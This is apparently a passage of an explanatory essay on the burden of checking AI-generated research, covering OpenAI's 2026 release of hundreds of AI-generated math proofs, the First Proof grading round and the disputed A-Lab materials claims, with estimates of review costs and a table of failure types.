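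Waiting for a formal proof also has a downside. OpenAI held back another piece of work until its Lean version was complete. After the company said the Lean version was done, mathematicians who had been advising on such releases argued, in a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that there was no scientific reason for further delay. Until the release, outsiders couldn't learn from the result or look for mistakes that a proof checker can't detect, such as a missing citation.

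### Who should do the checking?

The advisers belong to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. A week before the October release, the group published recommendations based partly on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) argues that a company that releases proofs nobody understands should do the preparatory work itself rather than leave it to mathematicians afterwards.

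| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models the public can't use | Used an unreleased model |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of problems and promised more |
| Cite related work and write readable proofs | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking at alternatives |
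| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported the number of problems attempted |
| Fund efforts to understand the results | Promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only some of it. The missing formal proofs and poor writing probably take up the most reader time, because each reader has to make up for them separately. If 20 specialists each lose a day to a confusing manuscript, a rewrite that takes the company two days would save 18 days overall.

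The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) rejected the release altogether. AHM's *Statements* (2026) objected the next day that mathematicians had not asked for the work and called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". AHM also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's request not to run such tests. The accusation is true, but AGMAI also recommends that companies with significant results release them responsibly and as soon as possible.

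AHM is a campaigning group whose members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, according to Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026). Unease about AI companies extends well beyond the group. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field.

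Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but he finds the case against solving open problems untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve an open problem and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once similar models become widely available. He also expects the ideas in the manuscripts to lead to useful new work once people understand them.

Other mathematicians were just as divided. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own papers in solutions to two very different problems. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least 13 of the problems, expected checking and digesting those proofs to take months. He found the quality of the writing varied wildly and feared the release would damage the mathematical community.

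Wilton also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its failure rate. The number of problems attempted gives a rough rate, but it doesn't show how the company chose the problems or which types the model tended to fail on.

OpenAI did not force anyone to read the manuscripts, but a mathematician whose project depends on one of these problems can't easily ignore a claimed solution. She may have to spend months reading it to find out whether to continue, even if she would rather work on something else.

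### What proper grading takes

First Proof is an example of review that was planned and paid for. After the pilot round in February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without experts. For the second round, the organisers hired specialists and brought them to Harvard for two days of grading. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* compares those two days with the half a year or more it takes to review a typical mathematical proof.

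The round had ten problems and four entrants: OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic groups. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, answered six or seven problems essentially correctly, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro answered four or five. The scores are ranges because the graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, and a few verdicts on borderline answers remained debatable even with paid experts in one room.

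The article doesn't give the exact number of solutions or graders. If every system answered every problem, there were 40 solutions to judge. With 20 graders, each solution would have taken about one working day of one grader's time. At that rate, one person would need a little over three years to review 722 manuscripts.

The real cost would probably be much higher. People who set First Proof problems typically have their own solutions, which graders can compare answers with. OpenAI's manuscripts had no such reference solutions, and some were very long, such as the 199-page manuscript on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

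A random audit would have been far more manageable. OpenAI could have paid 30 specialists to check 60 results chosen at random from those without formal proofs. Even at a week per result, they could have finished in two weeks. If they had found no serious errors, the error rate among such results would probably have been below 5%. Readers could have used the audit to judge how much to trust the remaining results, but not to tell which ones were wrong.

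### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Materials science had a similar dispute three years earlier, over results that had already passed peer review. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. The scattered X-rays form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target compound and estimated how much of the sample matched. If more than half did, the attempt counted as a success.

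*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's results and concluded that the lab had found no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the targets. The predictions had assumed that each metal would occupy its own positions in the crystal, but metals often mix at random across those positions. An ordered crystal usually produces extra X-ray diffraction peaks. A specialist would look for those, but the software accepted matches without them.

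Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made dozens of compounds with little human help, so the dispute was mainly about what those compounds were and whether they were new.

A specialist should have examined the X-ray patterns before the team announced the compounds as new. She could have discovered the problem by checking only a few. If 27 of the 41 identifications were wrong, a random sample of three would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one error.

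### Which failures happened and which are feared

These cases involve four different failures, and the evidence that each one happened is stronger than the evidence of lasting harm.

| Failure | Documented | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| Treating unreviewed work as checked | The A-Lab team announced new compounds on the strength of automated analysis | Readers trust OpenAI's unformalised proofs because others in the release have Lean versions |
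| Relying on results before review | A sign error in one OpenAI manuscript brought down two others | Outside researchers spend years building on a false result |
| Moving the cost of checking to outsiders | OpenAI released hundreds of results without complete formal proofs, and mathematicians began reading them | Specialists lose months to unplanned checking and stop volunteering for other reviews |
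| Drawing attention to famous problems | Experts worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, while most other manuscripts had few close readers | Errors survive in obscure results that other work depends on |

OpenAI caught the sign error within a day, probably before it did much harm outside the release. The A-Lab dispute took longer, but specialists raised doubts within days of publication. Both cases involved prominent claims that many people wanted to examine, so errors in less prominent work could last much longer.

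The burden on outsiders is the hardest to measure. Nobody has recorded how many hours mathematicians spent on the October manuscripts, or what they would otherwise have done with that time. Wilton's estimate of months was a forecast made two days after the release. Reviewers might withdraw, as they do in Achim's model, but some specialists may be more eager to read these manuscripts than to review an ordinary paper, because the manuscripts include some of the most important results in decades.

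Attention to famous problems is partly justified, because more work tends to depend on them. Leech and colleagues report that the release contains apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. But the value of a review depends on more than the importance of the problem. The quasi-Riemann proof already had a formal version with a short, clear statement, so reading it mainly improved people's understanding. A specialist who wanted to catch errors would have done better to start with an unformalised result that several other manuscripts cite, even an obscure one.
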